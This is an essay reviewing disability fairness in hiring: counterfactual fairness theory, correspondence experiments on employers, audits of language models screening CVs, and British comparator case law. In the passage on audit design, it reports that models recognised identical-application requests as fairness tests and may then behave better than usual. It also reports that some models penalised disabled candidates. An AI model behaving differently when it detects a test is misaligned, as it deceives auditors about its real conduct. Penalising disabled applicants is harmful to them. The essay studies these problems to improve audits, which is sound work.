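Kusner and colleagues tried the method on race and sex, using survey data on 21,790 American law students to predict first-year grades. The typical error was 0.873 for an ordinary model that used all the variables, 0.894 for one without race and sex, and 0.918 and 0.929 for two counterfactually fair models. The fair models' errors were therefore about 5 or 6% larger than the ordinary model's. The comparison favors the ordinary model if, as they believe, race and sex bias the grades themselves.

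A system can also fail the test for a good reason. *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* (Beigang, 2020) describes an imaginary transport department that predicts accident rates from driving ability before it issues licences. A severe visual impairment reduces driving ability, so the prediction would have been different without the impairment, and the department's system fails the test. Hardly anyone would call that unfair. Beigang proposes a weaker condition, under which disability may affect the prediction by no more than it affects the outcome being predicted.

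If using a screen reader makes no difference to job performance, a six-point penalty is still too large under this condition. But I'm wary of relying on it when the employer's own barriers reduce performance.

 

Suppose the job involves documents that the employer has never made accessible. Screen-reader users would then do the job more slowly, and the condition would permit penalizing them for a difference that the employer caused.

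*Simulating counterfactuals* (2023) uses another variant, which keeps the outcome's other direct causes at their observed values. In its recruitment example, changing an applicant's gender could change their given name but not their education, because education directly affects job performance. If speed directly affected performance in the same way, the screen-reader user's time would stay at 70 minutes and the employer would pass the test. Judges face a similar choice when they pick a comparator, the real or imagined non-disabled person whose treatment they compare with the claimant's.

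### Can a tester switch disability off?

These calculations treat disability as something a tester can remove without changing anything it doesn't cause. Critics have challenged this assumption for race and sex, and their arguments only partly apply to disability.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, focus on modularity, the assumption that each arrow in a causal diagram is a separate mechanism, so that changing one leaves the others as they were. They use Catholicism to show how this assumption can fail. Attending Sunday Mass and believing in papal infallibility are part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, so a diagram that shows them as effects of being Catholic is mistaken, because a cause has to be separate from its effects. If modularity held in that diagram, all Catholics could swap Mass for Saturday services at a synagogue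 without changing what "Catholic" means. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think the same is true of sex, many of whose supposed effects, such as who applies to study mathematics, are part of what sex means as a social status.

On the social model, a badly built timed test is part of the applicant's disability, so a tester can't remove the disability while leaving the test as it is. Flipping only the disability label looks especially odd on this view, because the altered record describes someone as non-disabled even though they still spend an extra 30 minutes struggling with the test.

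The two models also lead to different calculations. Under the medical model, the tester imagines the applicant taking the same test with different eyesight, which gives a time of 40 minutes. Under the social model, the tester imagines the applicant taking a better test with the same eyesight, which might give 50. With 45 correct answers, the applicant scores 45 under the medical model or 43 under the social model, and gets an interview either way. A screen-reader user with 43 correct answers would score 43 under the medical model, enough for an interview, but only 41 under the social model, which is too low. For that user, the system fails the fairness test under the medical model and passes it under the social model.

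Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, argue that switching someone's race makes sense only if race is a biological attribute, a view they consider scientifically outdated and potentially harmful. The closest equivalent to that view for disability is the medical model. But impairments are real in a way that biological races are not. People lose their sight, and some regain it, so "if this applicant could see" is a fairly clear supposition. However, it changes only the applicant's impairment, which the social model distinguishes from disability.

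A test that changes only disability must also specify when the change happens. An applicant who had been sighted since birth might have had a different education and career, and might never have applied. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, makes this point about race, and suggests that the problem in many such cases is that there are too many possible interventions to choose from. Kasirzadeh and Smart want developers to state which conception of a category they have adopted, whom they consulted about it and what they are holding fixed. For the hiring test, developers would state whether they are changing the applicant's eyesight or the test itself, and from what point in time.

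*Fairness of AI for People with Disabilities* (White, 2020) argues that counterfactual analysis is especially hard to apply to disability because disabled people's experiences and circumstances differ so much. Suppose a tester makes the other applicant disabled. The applicant might take 70 minutes and score 39 with a screen reader, or take 50 minutes and score 43 with a screen magnifier. Deafness might make no difference to a written test, leaving the score at 45. The applicant would lose the interview only with the screen reader. If the tester has a single yes/no field for disability and uses the average of the three times, about 53 minutes, the score is 42.3 and the system passes the fairness test.

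Kusner and colleagues reject averages because a system could strongly favour half the people in a group and strongly disfavour the other half without any average effect. Trewin suggests test suites that represent a broad set of disabled people. These would help, though someone would still have to decide which disabilities to include.

### Changing only what the employer is told

*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) avoids the objection by introducing counterfactual criteria that leave protected characteristics unchanged. Experimenters more often change one thing the decision-maker is told about a person, not the person's body or life history. In a paired test, a researcher sends employers two applications that match except for a sentence in one cover letter disclosing, say, a spinal cord injury. The researcher then compares the replies to measure the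 effect of disclosure.

Kusner and colleagues interpret experiments that vary the names on job applications as changing "race perception". Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that this doesn't remove the problem, because people who disagree about what race is will also disagree about what a perception of race is.

Weinberger has a better defence. You can't turn a forged painting into an authentic one to see how authenticity affects the price, but you can list an authentic painting as a forgery and see what buyers offer. The listing is a signal, and the experimenter has to give it the value it would have had if the painting really were a forgery. In a 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out CVs with stereotypically Black or white names, after a survey to check that people read the names as intended. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were disproportionately African-American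 but weren't perceived that way by respondents. This method doesn't require a settled theory of what race is, and a paired test of disability doesn't require a choice between the medical and social models.

Disclosure is a less clear signal than a name, however. Weinberger requires the signal to track the category reliably. Most people who disclose a disability are disabled, but many disabled applicants don't disclose, so a letter that doesn't mention disability could come from a disabled or a non-disabled person. An employer may also react to the decision to disclose, which some will read as candour and others as a request for help. The test measures what happens to people who disclose, and the result may not apply to those who don't.

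It is also harder than it looks to keep the rest of the application the same, because changing one detail can change how people interpret the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, imagine a society that believes in witches. When a woman in a pointed hat waves a stick and mutters, people there see a witch casting a spell. Without the hat, they just see a woman waving a branch and talking to herself. Disclosing a disability could similarly change how an employer interprets a two-year gap in a CV. The gap suggests illness next to a disclosed spinal injury, but might suggest travel without the disclosure.

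A researcher could remove the gap, or add a line saying that the applicant needs no adjustments. Either change would make the applications more comparable, but it would also remove some of the assumptions that disabled applicants face. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to defend their view of which assumptions an employer may fairly act on, since the data can't settle that question. They don't conclude that such experiments are impossible.

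These tests also have a statistical problem, which Heckman and Siegelman identified and Neumark addresses in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*. Even identical paper applicants can produce spurious evidence of discrimination, in either direction, if the groups differ in how much their unobserved productivity varies. Suppose employers expect disabled and non-disabled applicants with the same CV to have the same average ability, but with a standard deviation of 10 points for disabled applicants and 5 for the others. If the job requires 10 points more than the average, about 16% of the disabled applicants would qualify, compared with 2% of the others. If it requires 10 points less, 84% of the disabled applicants would qualify, compared with 98% of the others. The same employers would seem to favour disabled applicants in the first case and discriminate against them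 in the second. Neumark's correction needs a study that also varies other characteristics that affect hiring, so a single pair of matched CVs isn't enough.

With those precautions, a paired test can support the claim that information about a disability causes an employer or a model to respond worse. The objection about switching disability off does not undermine this claim, and many complaints about discrimination are of this kind. But the test doesn't cover disadvantages that arose before the application, such as a course that a disabled student couldn't attend. Weinberger accepts the same limit for race, where earlier discrimination may have cost a candidate the qualifications that the experiment holds fixed.

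It also doesn't help the screen-reader user, whose score stays at 39 whatever the employer is told. To find out how much the timed test disadvantages screen-reader users, the employer would have to vary the test, for example by randomly giving them either the existing version or an accessible one.

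## What have paired tests found in employers and language models?

Economists usually run paired tests on employers by sending fictitious applications to real job advertisements, a method called a correspondence experiment. The method is much older than language models, and its results are the usual benchmark for judging the models.

### Real employers

Ameri, Schur and colleagues (2018) ran the first such experiment on disability in the United States, reported in *The Disability Employment Puzzle*. They applied for 6,016 advertised accounting jobs. A third of the cover letters disclosed a spinal cord injury, a third disclosed Asperger's syndrome, and a third didn't mention disability. They chose accounting because neither condition should limit how well someone does the job, so an employer can't easily defend a gap in responses as a judgement about productivity. Half the applicants were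 fresh out of college, and half were certified public accountants with six years of experience.

Each employer got only one application, so the applications weren't strictly paired. Spreading the three kinds of letter evenly over thousands of openings allows the same comparison, and no recruiter could become suspicious after reading two nearly identical letters.

Letters that disclosed a disability drew 26% fewer expressions of interest than letters that did not, a discrimination ratio of 0.74. The drop was about the same for both disabilities. Most of the gap came from the experienced applicants. According to Rutgers, where most of the team worked, experienced applicants with a disability were 34% less likely to get a response than experienced applicants without one.

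The gap was also concentrated in private companies with fewer than 15 employees, which the Americans with Disabilities Act doesn't cover. This might mean that the Act narrows the gap, although Ameri and colleagues found no clear effect of the state laws that cover about half of these small companies.

They also describe two earlier European experiments. In France in 1992, Ravaud and colleagues varied whether applicants reported paraplegia. Applicants who didn't report it were 1.78 times as likely to get a positive response if they were highly qualified, and 3.2 times as likely if they were modestly qualified. In Belgium, Baert (2014) sent two applications to each of 768 openings, one of them disclosing blindness, deafness or autism. The response rate was 47% lower for the disabled applicants.

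| Experiment | Disability disclosed | Discrimination ratio |
|---|---|---|
| France, highly qualified | Paraplegia | 1 ÷ 1.78 = 0.56 |
| France, modestly qualified | Paraplegia | 1 ÷ 3.2 = 0.31 |
| Belgium | Blindness, deafness or autism | 0.53 |
| United States, all applicants | Spinal cord injury or Asperger's | 0.74 |
| United States, experienced applicants | Spinal cord injury or Asperger's | 0.66 |

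Better qualifications went with a smaller gap in France and a larger one in the United States. With only two experiments, run more than 20 years apart, this difference is hard to interpret.

*The State of Hiring Discrimination* (Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert, 2021), a meta-analysis of correspondence experiments published between 2005 and 2020, is the usual source for an average. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) uses it as the benchmark for human employers and gives its ratio for disability as 0.59 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.66), compared with 0.68 for Black applicants and 1.04 for women. IZA World of Labor's *Hiring discrimination across vulnerable groups* also puts the penalty for disability above the average penalty for race and ethnicity, although race is the most common subject of these experiments. Lippens and colleagues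 found that discrimination by race and national origin fell in Europe, but they found no other structural evidence of change over time.

These results don't explain why employers don't reply, because different motives can lead to the same lack of response. Some employers may dislike the idea of a disabled colleague. Others may expect lower output or expensive accommodations, although Ameri and colleagues cite research showing that most accommodations cost less than $500.

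### Language models as recruiters

Research on disability bias in language models began well before models started screening CVs. In 2020 Hutchinson and colleagues described social biases in language-processing systems as barriers for disabled people. Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues extended this research to hiring in *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024).

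Wang and colleagues' audit, from May 2026, is far larger. It covers 177 occupations, which account for nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, they generated 100 candidates from public data on the skills, education and experience it requires. They made eight copies of each candidate's CV, one for every combination of male or female, Black or White, and "reports a disability" or "reports no disability". From the resulting 800 CVs they drew 400 pairs per occupation, always from two different candidates, for a total of 70,800 comparisons for each of 29 models. Each prompt gave the job requirements and the two CVs in random order, and the model had to answer "1" or "2".

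The two candidates in a pair usually differ in qualifications as well as disability, so a simple count of wins would mix the two up. A regression separates them:

log(P(choose i) ÷ P(choose j)) = β × (difference in disability) + other terms

The other terms cover gender, race, education, work experience, grades, skills and the order of the CVs. If the candidates differ only in disability, these terms cancel, and e^β is the ratio of the disabled candidate's chance to the other candidate's.

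For the 20 instruction-tuned models, the kind people use as assistants, β was −0.066. This gives a ratio of about 0.94, meaning that disabled candidates were chosen 6% less often than otherwise identical rivals. They would win about 48 of 100 such contests. Based on the other weights in the regression, the penalty is equivalent to about six and a half months of education or seven weeks of work experience.

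The models varied a lot around the average, with some favouring disabled candidates and others penalizing them. Their results for gender and race were more consistent. Every instruction-tuned model favoured women, and all but two favoured Black candidates.

Wang and colleagues conclude that language models substantially reduce the disability penalty, with a ratio of 0.94 compared with 0.59 for human employers. They may be right, but the two ratios come from different tasks. Employers in a correspondence experiment can reply to every applicant or to none, whereas the models had to pick one of two. The employers also read about particular conditions, such as deafness or a spinal cord injury.

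The only cue the models were given was that a candidate "reports a disability", which could mean anything from dyslexia to quadriplegia. Such a line is also unusual in an American CV, and few real recruiters see a set of CVs in which everybody has declared a disability status. US employers generally can't ask applicants about disability, and *HireWatch* (2026), a test of whether language models comply with US employment law, lists this ban among its legal sources.

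The disability penalty was larger for candidates without work experience, at 11% (a coefficient of about −0.12), than for those with experience, at 7%. The CVs without experience also listed no general skills, because those appeared only in the experience section. This result is closer to the French pattern than to the American one. It is what you'd expect if a model relies more on group membership when it has less information about a candidate, though Wang and colleagues leave open whether its inferences about disabled people are accurate.

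### What post-training changed

Developers first pre-train a language model to predict ordinary text. They then post-train it with selected examples and feedback to make it follow instructions and respect human norms, a stage Wang and colleagues call alignment. Ten of the instruction-tuned models had a publicly available pre-trained version, so Wang and colleagues could compare each model before and after post-training.

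Post-training increased the disability penalty by 152%, the advantage for women by 396%, and the advantage for Black candidates by 413%. These percentages are large because the effects before post-training were tiny.

| Ten matched models | Before post-training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Disability coefficient | −0.035 | −0.087 |
| Disabled candidate's wins in 100 contests with an identical rival | 49.1 | 47.8 |
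| Weight of one year's work experience | 0.094 | 0.399 |
| Disability penalty in weeks of work experience | 19 | 11 |

The last row is harder to interpret because the models chose almost at random before post-training, with qualifications explaining practically none of their decisions. Afterwards, the weights on qualifications were 235% to 352% higher, while the disability penalty grew by 152%. Less random answers increase the size of every coefficient in a regression like this one. Because the penalty grew less than the weight of any qualification, a disabled candidate needs less extra experience than before to make up for it. But they lose slightly more often to an equally qualified rival, and the 152% figure reflects only this second change.

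The matched models are also all open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. Their average penalty after post-training is 0.087, compared with 0.066 for all 20 instruction-tuned models, so the other ten must have smaller penalties on average. Seven of those ten come from OpenAI and Google, and nobody outside those companies can check what post-training did to most of them.

Wang and colleagues examined training data to find out why post-training would help women and Black candidates but not disabled candidates. Only one model family in their sample, Olmo 3 from the research institute Ai2, has fully open training data. They had a language model sort the 110,295 examples in the safety category of Olmo 3's post-training data, and checked a sample of its labels against human labels.

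| Examples that | How disability compares |
|---|---|
| Mention the group at all | 4.6%, against 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race |
| Discuss how people see or treat the group | 22% fewer than gender, 33% fewer than race |
| Argue for the group's equal standing | 34% fewer than gender, 40% fewer than race |

So disability comes up nearly as often as race, but the examples are much less likely to say that disabled people deserve equal treatment.

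Wang and colleagues also measured how far changing one candidate's label moved the internal state of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model towards choosing that candidate. By the final layer, post-training had shifted this effect in favour of women and Black candidates and slightly against disabled candidates.

The explanation fits the results, but the evidence for it is a correlation in one family of models. The safety examples are about 5% of Olmo 3's instruction data, and the smaller Olmo 3 model has the largest disability effect of any in the study, so the family may not be typical. Researchers could test the explanation directly by adding examples about disabled people's equal standing, repeating the post-training and measuring whether the penalty shrinks. Until then, it is only a plausible guess that collecting such data would reduce the penalty.

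### Disability combined with other identities

In Wang and colleagues' data the effects add up, so a disabled woman faces the sum of the penalties for being disabled and for being a woman. The interaction terms, which would pick up any extra penalty or bonus for a combination, were all close to zero.

*The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (2025) found that disclosing a disability changed which race a model favored, in ways that depended on the model. Gemma mostly picked Hispanic candidates when the CVs didn't mention disability and White candidates when they did. GPT-4o mini and Mistral picked Black candidates more often when the CVs mentioned disability. The study tested only four models, so it's unclear whether the results apply more generally.

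In *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) asked six models to write a conversation between two hiring managers about an applicant for a job as a teacher or software developer. The applicant might be blind or autistic or have cerebral palsy, and the profile could also include a gender, a nationality or an Indian caste. They generated 2,820 conversations, five for each combination of 47 profiles, two jobs and six models.

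A language model then checked each conversation for eight kinds of harm, including "infantilization" (doubting a disabled person's competence or independence) and "tokenism" (valuing someone mainly for what they add to diversity). Its labels matched those of human annotators fairly well.

At least one harm appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates. In one, a manager wonders how a blind woman would "manage a classroom and interact with students". Three of the harms, including tokenism, aren't specific to disability. Adding a marginalized gender or caste raised these three by 10% to 51% on average, compared with 6% for identities such as man or Brahmin. Four widely used toxicity and content-safety tools flagged nothing.

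I'd be cautious about the 99.7%, because 26 of the 60 conversations (43.3%) about a candidate with no stated identity also contained a harm. Every definition of harm refers to a disability or some other identity, so it's hard to see what was labeled harmful in those conversations, and the labels may have been applied too readily. The categories are also broad. "With the right tools, they can be just as productive as anyone else" counts as harmful because it treats technology as a fix for disability, and offering help that the candidate hasn't asked for counts too. A manager could easily trigger one of these categories just by mentioning accommodations, and the prompt supplied little to talk about besides the candidate's identity, age and experience.

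The comparison between castes and genders is more reliable, since the same labelling model judged both. It is also compatible with Wang and colleagues' findings, because a model can choose two candidates equally often and still describe one of them as a way to fill a diversity quota.

### Should the two answers be the same?

The largest paired test outside hiring is probably *AccessEval*, by Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025). They wrote 234 neutral questions about education, finance, healthcare, hospitality, media and technology, made nine versions of each that mention a type of disability (2,106 in all), and gave both sets to 21 models. For example, they paired a question about how parents can support children's education at home with the same question about children with vision impairments.

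Panda and colleagues used two automatic measures to score each answer's tone and how favourably it portrayed people. They had another language model grade its quality, based on relevance, completeness, accuracy and clarity. They then counted the pairs in which the disability-related answer scored at least 5% lower than the neutral one. For GPT-4o, this happened in 51% of pairs for tone, 57% for portrayal and 49% for quality.

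If mentioning a disability made no difference and tone varied at random from answer to answer, the disability-related answer would still score lower about half the time, or somewhat less often once the 5% rule had removed the near-ties. On average across the 21 models, the disability-related answer scored lower on tone about 55% of the time, and for two of the models it did so 50% of the time. For questions about mental health, the figure is 44%. The highest figure for any disability is 67%, for hearing impairments. Panda and colleagues describe those answers as "over 67% more negative in sentiment", but 67% is the share of answers that scored lower, not the size of the drop.

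The formula doesn't subtract an allowance for chance. This could easily be estimated by asking each neutral question twice and counting how often the second answer scores lower than the first. The estimate matters even more for the quality score, because a grader that gives most answers an 8 will produce many ties, so the chance level could be far below half.

Panda and colleagues have two replies to this worry. The first is that they picked the 5% threshold to screen out small fluctuations and tested it on Llama-3.1-8B. That test is hard to interpret because it found quality drops in 58% of cases at that threshold, while the main results give 45% for the same model. Their better reply is that average quality scores were lower for disability-related questions in all 21 models. Random variation alone would be unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern, so there does seem to be a real difference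 in quality. The p-values are probably too small, though, because each neutral answer appears in nine pairs, so one lucky answer counts nine times.

Whether the difference is unfair depends on what a good answer to each question would include. A parent of a blind child wants to know about braille and audio books, so repeating the neutral answer word for word would be a failure. Requiring identical scores isn't quite right either, because a good reply to a wheelchair user planning a cruise should mention inaccessible ports and cabins, which will lower its tone score. Many of the disability-related questions are also narrower. "How can AI improve diagnostics?" is easier to answer completely than the same question about patients with mental health disorders.

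A fairer comparison would use neutral questions that are just as specialized, such as how parents can support children who are learning the violin. If models did equally badly on those, the problem would be specialized questions in general, but if they did better, disability would be the more likely cause.

Some failures can be found without a comparison. Panda and colleagues read the answers and found models recommending screen readers to people with hearing impairments and captions to people who can't see. One model suggested a nonexistent credit card programme for people with mental health conditions. For speech impairments, adding a list of suitable technologies to the prompt raised the quality score in most of the cases they tried, which suggests that missing knowledge is part of the problem. These failures are examples of Trewin's first kind of unfairness, in which a system works worse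 for disabled people, and the right test for them is whether each person got an answer they could use.

### How an audit can create a gap, or hide one

When a test makes a model choose between two candidates, the effect of their order can look like disability discrimination. For example, a model whose choices don't depend on disability might still pick the first of two equal CVs 80 times out of 100. If the tester always lists the non-disabled candidate first, the discrimination ratio will be 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25, which is worse than any in the table of human employers. Reversing the order in half the pairs brings the ratio back to 1.

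Two audits from September 2026 found effects of this kind in real models, though both studied race or ethnicity. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave nine open-weight models pairs of CVs that differed in a paragraph about community activities and interests. When the models had to pick one candidate from each pair, candidates from ethnic minorities seemed to be selected at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so for at least 94% of pairs, and the gap vanished. Scoring the CVs one at a time produced differences of less than 0.13 points out of 100.

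When forced to choose, the models mostly picked whichever CV came first. They also tended to pick CVs with the extra paragraph over CVs without it, and a paragraph with no ethnic content did best. A disability disclosure is also extra text, so if only one of two letters contains it, the letters differ in length and completeness as well as in what they reveal. Wang and colleagues avoided this by giving everyone a disability line, which made the test somewhat less realistic.

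Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated, ranked or made yes-or-no decisions on applications for jobs, loans and emergency care that varied only in the applicant's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a statistically significant gap. Being listed first improved a candidate's ranking by about 0.11 places, roughly twice the largest racial effect measured on the same rankings, although the estimates are too imprecise to be sure which is bigger.

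A side experiment with reworded instructions nearly produced a false finding. The racial gap seemed to reverse, with a raw difference of 0.32 points, but the Black and White names had been attached to different applications. Correcting for this reduced the difference to 0.01 points.

The design of an audit can also hide bias. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same application under four names, the models ranked all four equally every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. A model that has recognized the test may behave better than usual, so equal rankings of identical CVs are weak evidence that it is unbiased. Vohra and Ravikiran avoided this problem by mixing names with applications of varying quality and estimating the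 effect of race across many lists.

*Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) describes similarly conflicting results for two decision models, Jev and Laya. One audit of Jev found no demographic effect, which its author attributed to the model's tendency to favor the first-listed option and to choose "don't know" in difficult cases. Another study removed the "don't know" option and found confident stereotyped choices. Forcing a choice can therefore create a bias or reveal one, so testers need to run the test with and without that option.

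Wang and colleagues' audit holds up fairly well against these criticisms. They randomized the order of the CVs, and the order had almost no effect on the choices. Their candidates also differed in qualifications, so there was usually a real reason to prefer one. But they didn't allow ties, so a 6% penalty could come mostly from choices between nearly equal candidates. It would then matter much less to an employer who can interview both. The demographic block on every CV may also have revealed that the CVs were part of a test.

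A commercial example has more basic problems. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) present a method, developed mostly at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, that tests five characteristics, including disability. They say they vary one characteristic at a time, but none of their nine listed variants changes disability alone. The closest adds both a disability and fluency in English. If English helps and disability hurts, the two effects could cancel out and the system would look fair.

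They also rank each variant only against other CVs with the same variant. Suppose a system takes ten points off every disabled candidate. In a list where everyone is disabled, the order stays the same, so the ranking measures don't detect the penalty. The method also compares raw scores, which would show the ten-point difference. But an employer who looked only at the shortlist would miss a penalty that could exclude disabled applicants when they compete with non-disabled ones.

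### Are there newer tests of disability?

Few paired tests have examined disability bias in AI hiring. A review from April 2026, *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, still calls the subject "underexamined". Wang and colleagues tested no Anthropic models, and the newest they tested from OpenAI and Google were GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. Vohra and Ravikiran tested later models but changed only names, which can't signal a disability.

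Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026), working at Microsoft, did study disability specifically. For *DisaBench*, they developed 12 categories of harm with disabled people, and four evaluators with experience of disability judged 525 responses. Harm rates varied sharply between types of disability, which is another reason to distrust a single figure based on the words "reports a disability". *DisaBench* isn't a paired test, so it doesn't show how a non-disabled person would have fared.

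Results from older models may not hold for newer ones. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the same CV test on 14 models released over three years, with 24,024 pairs for each model, and found that the direction of hiring bias reversed between older and newer generations. Disability bias could have changed just as much since Wang and colleagues collected their data, but new tests would be needed to find out.

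## Which differences should be held fixed, and when is different treatment owed?

Wang and colleagues measured the disability penalty in language models by comparing candidates with the same work experience, which is a natural way to run an audit. But if a candidate has two years' less experience because she was in hospital, the regression attributes the resulting loss to her qualifications and counts none of it as a disability penalty.

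A mediator is a factor that disability affects and that in turn affects the outcome. Experience is a mediator here, as are the time an applicant takes on a test, employment gaps and days off sick. Whoever runs a fairness test has to decide whether to hold each mediator fixed or let it vary, and that decision often determines the verdict before anyone looks at the data.

### Who is the similar applicant?

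In the hiring example, the screen-reader user answered 45 questions correctly in 70 minutes, scored 39 and missed the cut-off of 42. Whether this was unfair depends on which other applicant the tester compares the user with.

| Matched on | The other applicant | Their score | Interview? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | 39 correct in 40 minutes | 39 | No |
| Correct answers and minutes | 45 correct in 70 minutes | 39 | No |
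| Correct answers only | 45 correct in 40 minutes | 45 | Yes |

The first two matches miss out as well, so the employer seems to have treated like cases alike. The third gets an interview, which suggests that the screen-reader user lost one by using a screen reader. In symbols, the tester is measuring

gap = Pr(interview | disabled, C = c) − Pr(interview | non-disabled, C = c)

where C is whatever the tester holds fixed. Suppose every disabled applicant uses a screen reader and takes 70 minutes, and everyone else takes 40. The gap is then 0 if C is the final score. If C is the number of correct answers, the gap at 45 is −1, the largest possible.

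If applicants are matched on final score, no scoring rule can fail the test. Even if the employer took another 20 points off anyone with a screen reader, two applicants with the same final score would still get the same result. The employer can claim that this rewards merit, but the match in the first row knows six fewer answers than the screen-reader user, which is hard to reconcile with equal merit on a knowledge test.

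Matching on correct answers isn't always right either. If the job has to be done quickly, an employer might reasonably take points off for slowness, and a tester who ignored time would then mistake an ordinary job requirement for discrimination. So the tester needs a way to decide which mediators belong in C.

### When is a mediator a fair requirement?

An employer hiring live captioners could test applicants' typing speed, which an impairment of the hands will usually lower. But some captioners work by repeating what they hear into speech-recognition software. The job requires keeping up with speech, and fast typing is only one way to do that.

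Four questions help to separate a real requirement from a habit:

1. Does the job need this, or only something that usually goes with it?
2. Does the measurement reflect it as accurately for disabled people as for others?
3. Would the difference remain after reasonable changes to both the test and the job?
4. Is the penalty in proportion to what the employer would otherwise lose?

Each of the four tests has a counterpart in British or American disability law, though no statute puts them in this form. A mediator can go into C if and only if it passes all four. Holding fixed a mediator that fails any of them would hide a disadvantage that the employer could have avoided.

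In the hiring example, completion time fails the first question unless the job demands speed. Suppose the job does. On the earlier figures, a better-built test would cut the screen-reader user's time from 70 minutes to 50, so the test itself accounts for 20 of the 30 extra minutes and four of the six points deducted. At most, the other ten minutes and two points reflect how fast the applicant would work. Deducting only those two points gives a score of 43, enough for an interview. Even two points may be too many, since the applicant could well be faster in software they have had a chance to set up.

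Employment gaps work in a similar way. A recruiter might mark down an applicant for a two-year gap spent recovering from a spinal injury. If a tester matches the applicant with someone who took two years off to travel, both lose the same points and the recruiter passes the test. Matching on skills alone would show that the applicant loses points because of the injury.

To answer the four questions, the recruiter has to explain what the gap is supposed to show. If the recruiter is worried about rusty skills, a short exercise would measure them directly, without penalizing applicants who had kept up to date. If the recruiter is worried that the applicant will leave again, two years of travel might be some evidence of that, but a healed injury is very little, and holding the gap fixed treats the two histories as equivalent.

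Absence is a harder case. Most jobs require someone to turn up, and an attendance record measures this accurately whatever the cause, so only the last two questions are left to argue about. The leading British case on comparators began with an employee who was off sick.

### An absent employee

Darren Clark had a physically demanding job with Novacold, a frozen-food business in Hull. After an injury in August 1996 he had trouble walking and couldn't lift heavy loads. Doctors could not say when he would be fit to return, and the company dismissed him in January 1997.

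Under the Disability Discrimination Act 1995, an employer discriminated if it treated someone less favourably, for a reason related to their disability, than "others to whom that reason does not or would not apply", and could not justify doing so. The employment tribunal compared Clark with someone who had been away just as long for a reason other than disability. Novacold would probably have dismissed that person too, so Clark lost. An appeal tribunal accepted the same kind of comparison.

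The England and Wales Court of Appeal chose a different comparison group in *Clark v TDG Ltd (t/a Novacold)* (1999). Lord Justice Mummery, with whom the other two judges agreed, found the phrase "that reason" ambiguous. It could mean being unable to do the job because of a disability, in which case the "others" include people who are unable to do it for some other reason. It could also mean being unable to do the job, whatever the cause, in which case the "others" are people who can do it. Mummery preferred the second reading, under which Novacold had treated Clark less favourably, because it would not have dismissed somebody who could do the job.

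Mummery's best argument used an example that the minister responsible gave when the bill was before Parliament. The minister said that a café that kept out all dogs, and so kept out blind people with guide dogs, would be discriminating unless it could justify the rule. On Novacold's reading, a blind customer with a guide dog should be compared with a sighted customer with a dog. The café would turn both away, so it would have nothing to justify. In a similar example from the official code on access to services, a waiter asks a disabled woman to leave because she has difficulty eating. Mummery thought she should obviously be compared with diners who could eat easily, not with diners who were struggling because the food was disgusting.

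He also pointed out that the race and sex discrimination laws of the time required the two people being compared to be in the same or not materially different circumstances, while the 1995 Act had no such requirement for employers. In sex discrimination cases, courts had made what he called "futile attempts" to work out the characteristics of a man comparable to a pregnant woman. His reading avoided a similar search for the non-disabled equivalent of a disabled employee.

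The drawback is that claimants can win the comparison very easily, so nearly everything depends on whether the employer can justify the treatment. The Court of Appeal ordered a new hearing on whether Clark's dismissal was justified. The tribunal had found the dismissal unjustified because keeping him on the books without sick pay would have cost Novacold nothing. But it had overlooked a passage in the official employment code, under which an employer could justify dismissing someone who could no longer do the main parts of the job if no adjustment, such as a move to a vacant post, was practicable.

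### A tenant and a pupil

In 2008 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected this comparison in *Lewisham v Malcolm*. Courtney Malcolm, a council tenant with schizophrenia, had sublet his home while he was not taking his medication, and so lost the legal protection of his tenancy. The council didn't know about his condition when it moved to evict him.

Nearly Legal's *Malcolm in brief* (2008) explains that the test depended on the landlord's own reason for acting. That reason had to relate to the disability, and the landlord had to know about the disability or be someone a court could treat as knowing. The council's reason was that Malcolm had sublet. It would also have evicted a tenant without schizophrenia for subletting, so it had treated Malcolm no worse. Of the five judges, only Baroness Hale would have kept the interpretation from Clark's case.

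According to the lecturers' union UCU, Lord Scott asked what the point was of comparing someone with people to whom the reason for the treatment didn't apply. The objection is serious because a landlord wouldn't evict a tenant for subletting if the tenant hadn't sublet, so on Mummery's approach the claimant always wins the comparison. Mummery answered that the other side could still justify its decision. But the housing part of the 1995 Act allowed only a short list of justifications, such as health and safety. Ordinary breaches of a tenancy weren't on it, so a landlord who lost the comparison would often have had no defence.

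*Child Support Agency v Truman* extended the ruling to employment. As UCU explains, this meant comparing a disabled employee on sick leave with a non-disabled employee who had been away for as long. Clark had lost under the same comparison in 1997. This comparison would also have let the café keep its ban on dogs without justifying it.

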